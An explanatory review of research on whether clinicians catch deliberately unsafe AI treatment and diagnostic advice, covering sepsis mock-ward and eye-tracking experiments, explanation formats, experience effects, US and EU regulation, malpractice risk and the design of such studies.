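# How explanation format, medical specialty and clinician experience affect the detection of unsafe AI advice

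## What unsafe AI advice is, and what it means to catch it

Clinicians now work with AI systems that propose a diagnosis, treatment or dose for a patient. They may accept, change or reject this advice, and hospitals and regulators rely on them to reject advice that would do harm. Researchers mostly use experiments to test whether clinicians do so. They show clinicians a mixture of good advice and deliberately bad advice, and record how the clinicians respond to each.

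*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in a mock ward in London, with a mannequin as the patient and an experimenter playing the nurse. In one case, the patient had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which came from infected and leaking heart valves. The patient's blood pressure was already high, but the AI display recommended far more vasopressor, a drug that narrows the blood vessels and raises blood pressure. Following that advice would have made a damaged heart pump against even more resistance. The researchers wrote the unsafe advice themselves and presented it as confidently as the sound advice the same doctors saw for other patients.

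Software like this is a form of clinical decision support. This loose term includes alerts and reminders, standard sets of orders, patient summaries, reference information and diagnostic suggestions, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which sets out which of these programs the US Food and Drug Administration regulates. The program advises and a clinician decides. In the sepsis experiment, the doctor assesses the patient, names a dose for the coming hour, sees the AI's dose, and then names a final dose, the only one that would affect a patient on a real ward.

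### Unsafe advice and incorrect advice

Advice is unsafe if following it would probably harm the patient. Incorrect advice is a wider category, because many mistakes do no harm. A patient whose harmless skin growth is mistaken for another harmless kind still rightly goes untreated, but one whose melanoma is mistaken for a harmless growth may die. If a study counts both mistakes equally in a single detection rate, readers can't tell how many dangerous errors clinicians missed.

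Studies create unsafe advice in different ways, and the method affects what their results mean. In sepsis, nobody knows the best dose of fluid or vasopressor for a given patient, so Festor and colleagues chose extreme overdoses and underdoses that most clinicians would find inappropriate. An independent panel of intensive care specialists validated the choice. This approach tests for harm directly, but extreme doses are easier to spot than moderately bad ones, and the researchers acknowledge that their definition may overstate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice. They also point out that if an AI is meant to improve on current practice, some of its correct advice will look wrong to most doctors, and a panel's agreement cannot distinguish that advice from advice that is actually unsafe.

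When a case has a reference answer, as medical images often do, experimenters can show clinicians an incorrect diagnosis and score whether they catch it. The reference answer may be a biopsy result or the agreed reading of several specialists. Scoring is straightforward, but it measures the detection of incorrect advice. Whether the error would have harmed a patient depends on the treatment that would have followed, which researchers have to work out separately.

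The fault can also lie in the model as a whole. Suppose that experimenters build a model that relies on the patient's age when it should use the chest X-ray. Many of its answers will be right, by luck or because age carries some information, and the wrong ones will follow a pattern. To catch this, a clinician has to work out what the model relies on, which is much harder than noticing one odd answer. Explanations ought to be most useful here, because they could expose the reliance on age even when the answer is correct. But in early imaging studies that Festor and colleagues cite, explanations did not help physicians identify biased models.

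### Noticing, overriding and escalating

Detection means recognizing that advice is unsafe or wrong, whatever the clinician does next. Overriding means deciding against the advice, and escalating means asking a senior colleague or a second clinician before deciding. After an override, someone still has to choose a treatment, and that choice can also be a bad one.

In practice, these do not always occur together. Two junior doctors in the sepsis study had decided to stop an unsafe recommendation, but a nurse working from a script then persuaded them to accept it. They had seen enough to object, but the patient would still have received the dose. A doctor who distrusts all software would have stopped the same dose without noticing anything wrong with it. A doctor can also detect an error and override the advice but still be influenced by it. Suppose she plans to give 0.05 micrograms of vasopressor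 per kilogram per minute, then sees that the AI recommends 0.50. She rejects that figure as absurd but prescribes 0.20, which is four times the dose she first thought right.

A doctor can disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous, so Festor and colleagues asked doctors separately how far they agreed with the advice, whether they wanted senior help, and whether they would stop the dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations outright. The 92% in the paper's abstract also includes cases where the doctor asked for a senior opinion, on the assumption that the senior doctor would most likely have rejected the advice.

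Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Both terms describe an outcome without specifying its cause. One possible cause of over-reliance is automation bias, which Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, define as a tendency to disregard contradictory information, or not to search for it, once a person has accepted a machine's answer as correct. The FDA uses the term more broadly, for the human tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, and divides the resulting errors into commission (following incorrect advice) and omission (failing to act because no prompt came).

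The narrower sense is more useful for interpreting experiments. A doctor may check everything and still accept a wrong dose from the AI because she does not know the drug well. She has over-relied on the AI, but a warning to look harder would not have prevented the error. Better training or a call to a colleague might have.

### Why explanations ought to help

Many systems give grounds for their advice along with the advice itself. The grounds may take the form of a coloured overlay on an image, a few similar past cases, a probability or a paragraph of reasoning. One hope is that they let a clinician "debug" the advice, as Nagendran and colleagues put it. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

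1. The advice is bad.
2. The explanation shows a flaw in it.
3. The clinician sees the flaw.
4. The clinician overrides the advice.

For the sepsis patient, the system might justify its dose with a ranked list of the inputs that most affected the result. If blood pressure is not on the list, the doctor could realise that the clearest evidence against the drug hardly affected the calculation, and refuse the dose.

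Advice that departs from usual practice is sometimes an improvement on it, and a doctor who finds the explanation strange may then reject a good dose. When the advice is bad, the explanation may fail to show it. Nagendran and colleagues warn that explanations can themselves be incorrect or too simple. An accurate explanation can also be unhelpful. If it lists blood pressure second among the factors the model used, the doctor learns that the model used blood pressure but not whether it did so sensibly.

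The doctor then has to look at the AI's output. In the eye-tracking study, 19 intensive care doctors looked more at the AI screen when its advice was unsafe, but not clearly more at the explanations, though the group was too small to rule out a difference. Looking may not be enough, because a doctor who does not know why leaking valves call for caution with vasopressors can read the whole list and find nothing wrong. A doctor who sees the flaw may still follow the advice because a colleague sounds sure of it, or because she fears the consequences of ignoring the AI.

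Failures at each step compound. Suppose the explanation reveals the flaw in 80% of cases of bad advice, clinicians see the flaw in 80% of those, and they act on it in 80% of those. The explanation then leads to an override in only about half of the cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how reliable each step would have to be before anyone could treat explanations as a safeguard.

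Clinicians can also reach the right decision without these steps. Doctors reject absurd doses because they know the drug, whatever else is on the screen. A high rejection rate in a study that displayed explanations is therefore weak evidence that the explanations had any effect. To measure their effect, researchers need a comparison group that sees the same advice without explanations.

An explanation can help clinicians when the AI is right, and raise their trust in it, while making them worse at noticing when it is wrong. Evidence of either benefit therefore doesn't show how the explanation affects their ability to catch errors. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100, and an explanation leads clinicians to accept 80% of its advice instead of 70%, whether the advice is right or wrong. They now accept nine more right answers and one more wrong one. Their average accuracy probably rises,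 and they may well describe the system as more trustworthy, but they catch two of its ten errors instead of three.

### What rests on the clinician's check

US law gives the clinician's check a formal role. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision support software has not counted as a medical device and so falls outside the FDA's device rules. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from ordinary medical information and support a professional's judgment without replacing it. Its maker must also intend the professional to be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, rather than rely primarily on the software. To meet the independent review criterion, the FDA's current non-binding guidance, dated 29 January 2026, recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the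 algorithm, along with relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

This criterion comes close to putting the argument for explanations into regulation, since the FDA reduces its oversight when clinicians have the means to check the advice. But the criterion concerns what the developer intends the software to let clinicians do. The FDA notes that some developers may need to run usability tests, but it does not ask them to measure how often clinicians catch bad advice.

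Software for urgent decisions cannot qualify for exemption from device regulation, because the FDA thinks that clinicians are unlikely to have time for an independent review and that automation bias increases under time pressure. For the claim about automation bias, it cites only a 2004 paper from an aerospace conference. A tool that set vasopressor doses hour by hour would presumably remain a regulated device, and a tool that reads X-rays certainly does.

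The rules are less settled for generative AI, which can write out its reasoning in prose. The FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on such devices in August, and Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI in the coming year. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make developers responsible for these products, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them.

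In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output when necessary. Amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 delayed the start date of this duty for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe expressed some regret that the device industry's AI duties will not run through existing device law alone, as the industry had wanted. The industry may still get much of this, because a European Commission proposal of December 2025 would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed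 as high risk* (2026). The European Parliament is due to vote on the device reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

Clinicians who override the AI may take on a legal risk. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reported in November on simulated malpractice trials that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues ran with mock juries. In one case, the AI flagged a brain bleed, the radiologist saw none, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Jurors sided with the plaintiff 72.9% of the time. In another, the AI flagged a lung cancer that the radiologist missed, and the patient died. Jurors sided with the plaintiff 78.7% of the time. They did so less often when the AI had agreed with the radiologist, but Bettelheim gives no percentages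 for that condition, so the size of the difference is unclear from his article. A smaller share of jurors ruled against the doctor when they also had data on the AI's error rate.

In both cases, a doctor disagreed with an AI that was right. Neither tests how jurors would treat a doctor who followed unsafe advice and harmed someone. When deciding, though, a doctor does not know whether the AI is right, and an override that turns out badly leaves evidence that it was. This gives her a reason to follow doubtful advice or order another scan to be safe, which is the effect that worries Bernstein. It is unclear how much weight to give this, since mock juries are not courts and there are few precedents. Even so, in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for state and federal laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Bernstein's group has also found that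 double-checking the AI's results could lower a doctor's malpractice risk, if the doctor has time to do it.

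## Intensive care experiments with safe and unsafe dosing advice

Most research on how clinicians use AI advice concerns diagnosis, but the sepsis experiments concern treatment. Because some include advice that would have injured a real patient, they are the most direct evidence on whether doctors stop such advice. Two groups ran the experiments. The group at Imperial College London built the mock ward and mainly studied whether doctors follow a dose or stop it. The group at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh became interested in doctors who neither follow the advice nor stop it.

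### The dosing task and the AI Clinician

A patient with sepsis often has such low blood pressure that too little blood reaches the organs. Doctors can raise the pressure with intravenous fluid, a vasopressor, or both, but excess fluid can collect in the lungs and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm. Guidelines suggest starting with about 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight and adding a vasopressor if the pressure stays low, but they allow doctors to adapt this to the patient. According to *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026), it is still unclear how freely to give fluid and how early to start vasopressors. Heart failure or kidney damage can also limit the use of both treatments.

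Doctors who see the same chart often choose different doses, which shows how uncertain the right dose is. Before any AI advice appeared, the 19 doctors in the eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues chose fluid doses that differed from the group's mean by an average of 217 ml per hour. The task was also a little unnatural for them, because intensive care doctors usually set a target for blood pressure or urine output and leave the nurse to adjust the dose.

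The best-known software for this task is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from outcomes which action to take at each step of a sequence. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), it learned from the records of 17,083 patients with sepsis in Boston intensive care units. The developers cut each stay into four-hour blocks, and a clustering algorithm assigned each block to one of 750 patient states based on vital signs, blood results and similar data. The developers reduced treatment to 25 options, each combining one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels.

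For each state *s* and treatment *a*, the software estimates Q(*s*, *a*), the future reward expected from giving that treatment in that state. Survival earns a reward and death a penalty. The software recommends the treatment with the highest Q-value, even if another scores almost as high. In a hypothetical case where a vasopressor scores 62 and fluid scores 60, it recommends the vasopressor. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), who rebuilt the system on newer data for *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, report that it often gives several treatments similar values.

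Q-values are hard to verify because hospital records show what happened after the treatments doctors chose, not what would have happened under the software's choices. Researchers therefore give extra weight to past patients whose doctors happened to act as the software would have, which can let a few patients dominate the estimate. Critics found that early systems of this kind sometimes recommended nonsensical treatments and undertreated the sickest patients. Some odd recommendations come from the 25 dosing options themselves. In the version that Sivaraman and colleagues rebuilt, the third of the five fluid levels was 75 ml over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". A doctor checking such a system has to work out whether an odd dose reflects a real pattern in the data or a flaw in the method.

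### Advice shifts doses, with or without an explanation

The Imperial group's 2023 experiment used the AI Clinician's own recommendations. Nagendran and colleagues recruited 86 intensive care doctors, who read cases on a computer and chose hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor. After four practice cases, each doctor completed twelve more, which appeared on four versions of the screen. One version showed only the patient's data. The other three showed the data with either the spread of doses that other doctors had given similar patients, the AI's dose, or the AI's dose and an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient on different versions, so the researchers could compare how each version affected the doses chosen for that patient.

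Seeing the AI's dose shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml per hour, compared with those of doctors who saw only the data. When the AI also gave an explanation, the shift was 85 ml per hour. Vasopressor doses shifted by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without the explanation. The shifts were slightly smaller when doctors instead saw what other doctors had prescribed, but this difference could have been due to chance. Doses also varied more between doctors when the advised dose was higher than they would otherwise have given, and less when it was lower.

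This experiment had the comparison group needed to test explanations, and the explanation made no visible difference. But the explanation was weak. It listed the five measurements on which the patient came closest to the average for their assigned state. This supports placing the patient in that state but doesn't explain why the recommended dose suits patients in it. The list would have been the same if the software had recommended a dangerous dose for the correct state. Some doctors also commented that the listed variables made no physiological sense.

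The size of the shift is also hard to interpret, because nobody had labelled the doses safe or unsafe. If half the advice were good, and an explanation led doctors to move 20 ml per hour further towards the good doses and 20 ml per hour less towards the bad ones, the average shift wouldn't change, even though the explanation had helped doctors tell good advice from bad. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that this explanation didn't make the AI more persuasive overall, but little evidence on whether it helped anyone spot a mistake.

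Doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the explained advice more closely than those who thought them useless. Years of clinical experience also had no clear relationship with following the advice.

### Most doctors stop an extreme dose

In the mock-ward study, Festor and colleagues labelled each recommendation safe or unsafe in advance, and doctors who piloted the cases agreed with 93% of the labels. They then put 38 other doctors through six patients each, for 228 trials, 152 with safe advice and 76 with unsafe advice. The first recommendation was always safe, so that each doctor began with some trust in the software. The researchers told the doctors that the tool had performed well on past records but that nobody had yet evaluated it prospectively.

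The 38 doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. That is about 63 unsafe doses and 44 safe ones, so roughly two in five of the doses they stopped were safe. The rate for safe advice matters because a doctor who stopped every dose would catch all the unsafe ones. The large gap between the two rates is good evidence that these doctors could distinguish unsafe advice from safe advice.

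The 29% is harder to interpret, because stopping a "safe" dose may be a reasonable difference of opinion where specialists disagree on dosing. Even so, if doctors stop three in ten of a tool's sound recommendations, patients lose a good part of whatever benefit it offers.

The abstract's figures of 92% and 29% are not directly comparable, because only the 92% counts requests for senior help, which add about seven unsafe recommendations. Doctors asked for senior help in 40% of trials before seeing any advice, in 57% after unsafe advice and in 36% after safe advice. Unsafe advice prompted some of the requests, but many doctors would have asked anyway because they found the patient difficult. Such a request may well save the patient, but it doesn't show that the doctor noticed anything wrong with the dose.

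The distinction between stopping unsafe advice and asking for help matters most for junior doctors, defined as those with less than five years in intensive care. Juniors stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and seniors 83%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Juniors wanted a second opinion in 70% of trials, compared with 28% for seniors. Juniors either stopped or asked for help with 94% of unsafe recommendations, and seniors 91%. The juniors' combined figure depends heavily on a colleague being available, so 79% is more relevant when no senior doctor is free. Festor and colleagues suggest that juniors may need to use some tools only where they have access to senior advice.

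After one of each doctor's two unsafe recommendations, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind, raising the technology's benefits and limitations and legal questions. Doctors kept their original decision in 36 of 38 cases. In the other two, junior doctors accepted a dose they had first stopped. Only doctors who had initially refused the dose could be persuaded to accept it, so the rate among them was closer to two in 32. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 20%. The researchers think a short briefing on the points the nurse raised might have prevented both reversals, but they did not test this.

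Researchers measure how far a doctor moves towards the advised dose with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final dose − first dose) / (advised dose − first dose)

The weight runs from 0, when the doctor ignores the advice, to 1, when the doctor adopts it fully. In the earlier example, the doctor planned a dose of 0.05 but prescribed 0.20 after seeing advice of 0.50. The dose moved 0.15 out of a possible 0.45, so the weight was one third.

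Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in this measure between safe and unsafe advice. Vasopressor doses moved by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and only 0.01 after safe advice, mainly because the unsafe doses were so extreme. These averages combine doctors who stopped the dose with doctors who allowed it, so it's unclear how much the first group changed their own doses. In at least one of the scenarios where unsafe advice had a marked influence, that influence was not apparent among doctors who didn't ask for senior help. This is somewhat reassuring if the doctors who ask for help receive it.

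### Where the doctors looked

Nagendran and colleagues had no comparison group that saw the dose alone, so they could study the effect of explanations only indirectly, using data from the 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses worked properly. Only 32% of these doctors were senior, compared with 55% of the full sample.

The screen displayed four explanations at once, one in each corner. The researchers wrote them to resemble what a real reinforcement-learning system could produce:

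- a sentence on the Q-value difference, meaning how much better the model rated its own dose than the alternatives
- the change in the patient's short-term risk of death that the model predicted after the change in dose
- the five inputs that contributed most to the recommendation, in order of importance
- the three past cases that had most influenced the model during training

The first two explanations come from the model's own estimates of what the dose will do. If the model wrongly predicts that a vasopressor will help, it will probably also show a large Q-value advantage and a fall in the risk of death, which may make the bad dose more convincing. The ranked inputs and past cases give a doctor more information for checking the advice. For instance, if none of the three past patients had leaking heart valves, the doctor could see that they were a poor match.

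Eye trackers counted doctors' fixations, the moments when the eye holds still on one spot. Doctors averaged 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. For the explanations, the averages were 94 and 75, a difference that could have been due to chance. Doctors also did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin after unsafe advice. Festor and colleagues interpret this as a sign that doctors made no outward attempt to debug the recommendation. But the doctors had already examined the patient, so they may not have needed to recheck details they remembered, such as high blood pressure.

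Nagendran and colleagues say that their results call into question the use of explanations as a safeguard. Even this cautious claim may be too strong, mainly because the explanations for a given patient were identical whether the dose was safe or unsafe. The researchers did this deliberately, to avoid adding explanation quality as another variable. But it meant that the explanation for an unsafe dose had no special flaw for a doctor to find, so the experiment did not really test the argument for explanations. A doctor who glanced at the four corners and moved on may have judged the explanations correctly.

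The sample was also very small. The average of 94 fixations is about 25% higher than 75, not far from the 37% rise for the whole screen. The researchers' later calculation indicated that they had too few doctors to detect a difference. Because everyone saw all four explanations together, a useful one could also have gone unnoticed among three useless ones.

How long doctors look at an explanation is an imperfect measure of how much they use it. They can take in a bar chart in a second or two, while a description of three past patients takes longer to read. After adjusting for the space each explanation took up, doctors looked most at the past cases, yet these were the only explanation they rated clearly below explanations in general. Across all four types, doctors' usefulness ratings did not match how much they looked at each explanation.

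A doctor who immediately sees that a dose is absurd has little reason to read the explanation for it. Explanations could help more with moderately bad doses, which a tired doctor might accept, but the study didn't test any doses of that kind.

Nagendran and colleagues outline a better experiment with six conditions, in which safe and unsafe advice would each come with a good explanation, a poor one or none. Separating the effects of the four types of explanation would take at least ten conditions. They also cite an experiment with non-clinicians in which both good and poor explanations made advice more influential. If doctors respond the same way, explanations would make them more likely to accept unsafe doses. The mock-ward data can't rule this out.

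### Doctors who neither accept nor reject

In the Imperial experiments, advice is mostly something to follow or stop. In a 2023 study, Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud as they treated four patients on screen. The clinicians had no AI for the first patient, a plain-text recommendation for the second, a recommendation with a chart of the features behind it for the third, and a chart comparing five possible treatments for the fourth. The researchers chose cases in which the AI disagreed with what clinicians had most often done for similar patients.

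The clinicians rated the AI as more useful when it came with the feature chart, and said it increased their confidence more. But they chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time whichever version they saw, compared with 33% when they had seen no recommendation. Everyone saw the versions in the same order, so some of the better ratings may be due to growing familiarity with the tool. The study was also too small to detect modest changes in agreement with the AI.

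The recordings suggested that the agreement rate left out much of how clinicians used the AI's advice. Seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout. Three either accepted each recommendation in full or rejected it, and two accepted at least part of every recommendation. The other twelve did what the researchers call negotiating. They followed the advice on fluid but not on the vasopressor, agreed on the drug but changed the dose, or delayed part of the plan for an hour or two. One clinician was about to follow a recommendation to start a vasopressor, rechecked the chart, saw that the patient had received no fluid, and decided to give some as well. Seniority did not explain these differences, and both clinicians who always accepted at least part of the advice were attending physicians, the most senior grade.

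In one negotiation, a clinician came close to using the explanation to debug the AI. The clinician studied the feature chart, could not see why a low level of urea in the blood should lead to fluids instead of vasopressors, and rejected the AI's advice. However, there was no agreed correct treatment for these patients, so the advice may have been good. Like the explanations in the Imperial group's 2023 experiment, the chart explained only how the model had classified the patient, so it could not have answered the clinician's question.

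Advice can affect doctors' decisions before they evaluate it. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman and colleagues tested seven AI displays on 25 doctors training in intensive care. For one patient, every display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid from the body. Of the 19 doctors who saw a display for this patient, 12 considered giving diuretics and nine gave them. Of the six who saw no AI, one considered diuretics. The groups are tiny, but the difference is large, and some displays named diuretics without recommending them. AI displays could presumably lead doctors to consider a harmful option in the same way.

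### Imperfect advice in difficult cases

Think-aloud studies can't show whether negotiating leads to better treatment. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised experiment, published in October as *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They used a newer model that finds the 100 most similar cases in past records and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. They first evaluated it on 6,928 patients whose records it had not learned from. Overall, its recommendations looked better than the original doctors' decisions. For patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, the kind of complex case where clinicians most want help, the estimate favoured the doctors, though not by a statistically clear margin.

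The researchers therefore tested the model on cases where it was weak. They recruited 228 critical care physicians in the United States, 78% of whom described themselves as experts in treating sepsis. Each physician worked through four to six complex cases, choosing from 14 to 16 treatments per case. Five specialists, who did not see the AI's output, had already scored every treatment from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). A choice counted as optimal if it had the highest score available for that patient.

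Each physician made one decision unaided and the others with one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Earlier research had suggested that the less prescriptive formats would protect physicians from bad advice by leaving more reasoning to them.

| What the physician saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
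|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Giving physicians a single recommendation worked best, and clearly better than telling them which options to avoid. The last column shows a simulation in which the researchers sampled from the unaided physicians' choices that agreed with the AI.

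Most of the gap between 56.3% and 31.8% can be explained without assuming that physicians made good use of the AI's advice. A physician who ignored the advice would have chosen optimally about 47% of the time. Only the remaining nine points would have to come from seeing the advice, and after correction for multiple comparisons, that difference could have been chance (p = 0.077). The advantage over unaided physicians was also weaker in the preregistered analysis, which used the full seven-point scale. It would be premature to say that showing physicians a flawed recommendation improves their decisions, but there is better evidence that it did not reduce their performance to the AI's level.

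How they avoided this complicates a simple account of over-reliance, in which a doctor who meets bad advice either fails by following it or succeeds by rejecting it. By this standard, the physicians who saw a single recommendation did over-rely on the AI. The share choosing exactly what it recommended rose from 8.0% to 26.8%, and the size of the rise did not differ significantly between good and poor advice.

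But when the advice was poor, other physicians seem to have moved to a treatment next to the AI's, one step away on a grid of fluid and vasopressor levels. The share choosing these neighbouring treatments rose from 25.5% to 38.8%, although this rise alone could have been chance. When the advice was good, the share fell from 48.7% to 21.3%, and the difference between the two changes is statistically strong. With poor advice, the neighbouring treatments were also far more likely to be optimal than those further away.

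Sivaraman and colleagues call this advice adaptation. For a woman with a kidney infection and very low blood pressure, the share of physicians who made the vasopressor conditional on her response to fluid rose by 24 percentage points with the AI's recommendation. The software could not recommend a conditional plan, so the physicians must have devised it themselves. A few wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient, and one of them "felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

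Recording only whether these physicians accepted or rejected the advice would have classed them all as rejecting it and missed the AI's influence on them. Some of their best decisions would also have been counted as failures if every move towards poor advice had been treated as over-reliance.

The less prescriptive formats did not prevent over-reliance either. When a list of treatments to avoid wrongly included a good one, the share of physicians choosing a treatment on the list fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. When a list of treatments to consider contained poor options, the share choosing one of them rose from 1.8% to 17.8%. Some physicians who saw several options complained that the options contradicted each other, and the researchers suspect that working through them drew attention away from the patient.

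The adaptation result calls for some caution because the researchers added the analysis after collecting the data, to explain the main finding, and it is based on six cases. Harmless second-best treatments and dangerous ones also both count as misses in the main outcome, so it is a poor measure of how often physicians chose a treatment that would have hurt the patient.

Moving partway towards bad advice helps only if the right treatment lies in that direction and not too far from where the doctor stops. In these six cases, the right treatment was often very close to the AI's recommendation. In the mock ward, the unsafe doses were extreme, so a doctor who started with a sensible dose and moved partway towards the AI's would have moved towards a harmful one.

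## How studies measure whether clinicians catch unsafe advice

The mock-ward doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe doses, but they would probably have stopped a smaller share if one dose in a hundred had been unsafe instead of one in three. It is therefore hard to compare detection rates from different studies without knowing how the researchers set up each test and what they counted.

### Vignettes, images, simulations and live use

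In a vignette study, clinicians judge written or on-screen cases away from patients. Everyone gets the same information, so differences between their answers can't come from differences between patients. Recruitment is also fairly easy because doctors can take part from any computer. The main drawback is that vignettes leave out how doctors adjust treatment over time. On a ward, a doctor can give some fluid, watch the blood pressure and change her mind, so she may correct a bad dose that she never recognised as bad. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, most randomised evidence on language models also comes from static text cases or structured tasks. Such studies can't show whether a wrong suggestion halfway through a consultation stops the doctor from asking the question that would have exposed it.

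Image-reading studies lose less realism, because radiologists already read images on a screen. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), for example, 85 clinicians saw chest X-rays with some background on the patient and a finding proposed by the AI, such as pneumonia. They rated the finding as definitely, maybe or not present. But participants in such a study know that no patient will be harmed if they are wrong.

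A physical simulation like the mock ward restores the colleague, the monitor and a simulated patient to examine, but its sample is small. It also lacks the pressure of a real ward, since Festor and colleagues set no time limit for decisions and no other patients needed the doctor's attention.

In live use, decisions affect real patients, so researchers can't plant unsafe advice. They have to wait for the system to make mistakes and rely on someone to recognise them. In the trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) in 6.5% of the model's responses. The researchers say that cardiologists overseeing the model identified most hallucinations, but the 6.5% can't include errors that the reporting cardiologists missed.

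Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms with known answers into a hospital's normal breast-screening workload under fictitious names, and kept the readings out of the official records. A hospital could plant bad AI advice in the same way to test whether clinicians catch it, but only where they work from images or records alone, not at the bedside.

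### Arranging the errors

Many experiments ask participants for one judgement before the advice and another after it. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor design. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance on AI, mostly outside medicine, and 20 used a design of this kind. The first judgement helps researchers tell whether the AI misled a doctor or the doctor would have made the same mistake alone.

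But asking for a first judgement may change the result. A doctor who has committed to an answer has a reason to defend it, and has already done the thinking that a busy clinician might skip. Making people decide first is a form of cognitive forcing, which means getting users to think harder about advice. Raees and Papangelis list it among the interventions that improve reliance. Experiments that ask for a first judgement may therefore overstate how well clinicians would catch errors if they saw the AI's answer from the start. Researchers can avoid the problem by having other clinicians, or the same clinicians on other cases, work without AI.

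In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered three times: alone, after seeing the model's answer, and after seeing its reasoning. The reasoning did not undo the effect of biased answers, but the physicians had already committed to an answer twice before they saw it. This design needs few participants, but a group that saw the answer and the reasoning together would have provided a better test of the reasoning's effect.

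Planted errors have to be common enough to measure but rare enough that participants keep taking the system seriously. As in the mock ward, researchers often start with good advice to build trust. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the first 10 suggestions were all correct and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Ten images still give participants very little experience with the system compared with months of using a reliable product.

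Participants also respond to what they are told about the system. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, told some participants that their software was highly reliable but not perfect, and others that it was only reasonably reliable. After every decision, participants learned whether the advice had been right. Clinicians seldom get feedback so quickly, since a missed cancer may take a year or more to show. Researchers tend to wait until the debriefing to reveal that some of the advice was deliberately unsafe, because participants who knew this beforehand would search for the planted errors.

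### Why a test of explanations needs six conditions

Nagendran and colleagues proposed testing both safe and unsafe advice with a good explanation, a poor explanation or none, which gives six conditions. The invented figures below show why a test of explanations needs all six.

| Share of advice rejected | No explanation | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe advice | 30% | 20% | 20% |
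| Unsafe advice | 80% | 85% | 65% |

If the researchers tested only good explanations, they would conclude that explanations raise the catch rate from 80% to 85% and miss the fall to 65% when the explanation is poor. If they left out the condition without explanations, they would find a 20-point gap between good and poor explanations but couldn't tell that 15 of those points come from poor explanations lowering the catch rate. If they left out safe advice, they couldn't tell whether a good explanation had helped doctors recognise bad doses or had made them suspicious of every dose.

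A good explanation of unsafe advice helps the clinician see the flaw. For the sepsis patient, a list of the model's inputs would show that blood pressure was missing. A poor explanation might give sensible physiological reasons that the model never used. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) warns that users may reject correct advice because its explanation fails to support it, or accept wrong advice because its explanation is persuasive.

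*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) provides some evidence that explanation quality matters. In its experiment, people classified birds with AI support, and deliberately incorrect explanations lowered their accuracy, especially among non-experts. But such experiments have compared correct explanations with plainly misleading ones. Explanations from real systems are more likely to be partly right, and clinicians may find those harder to judge.

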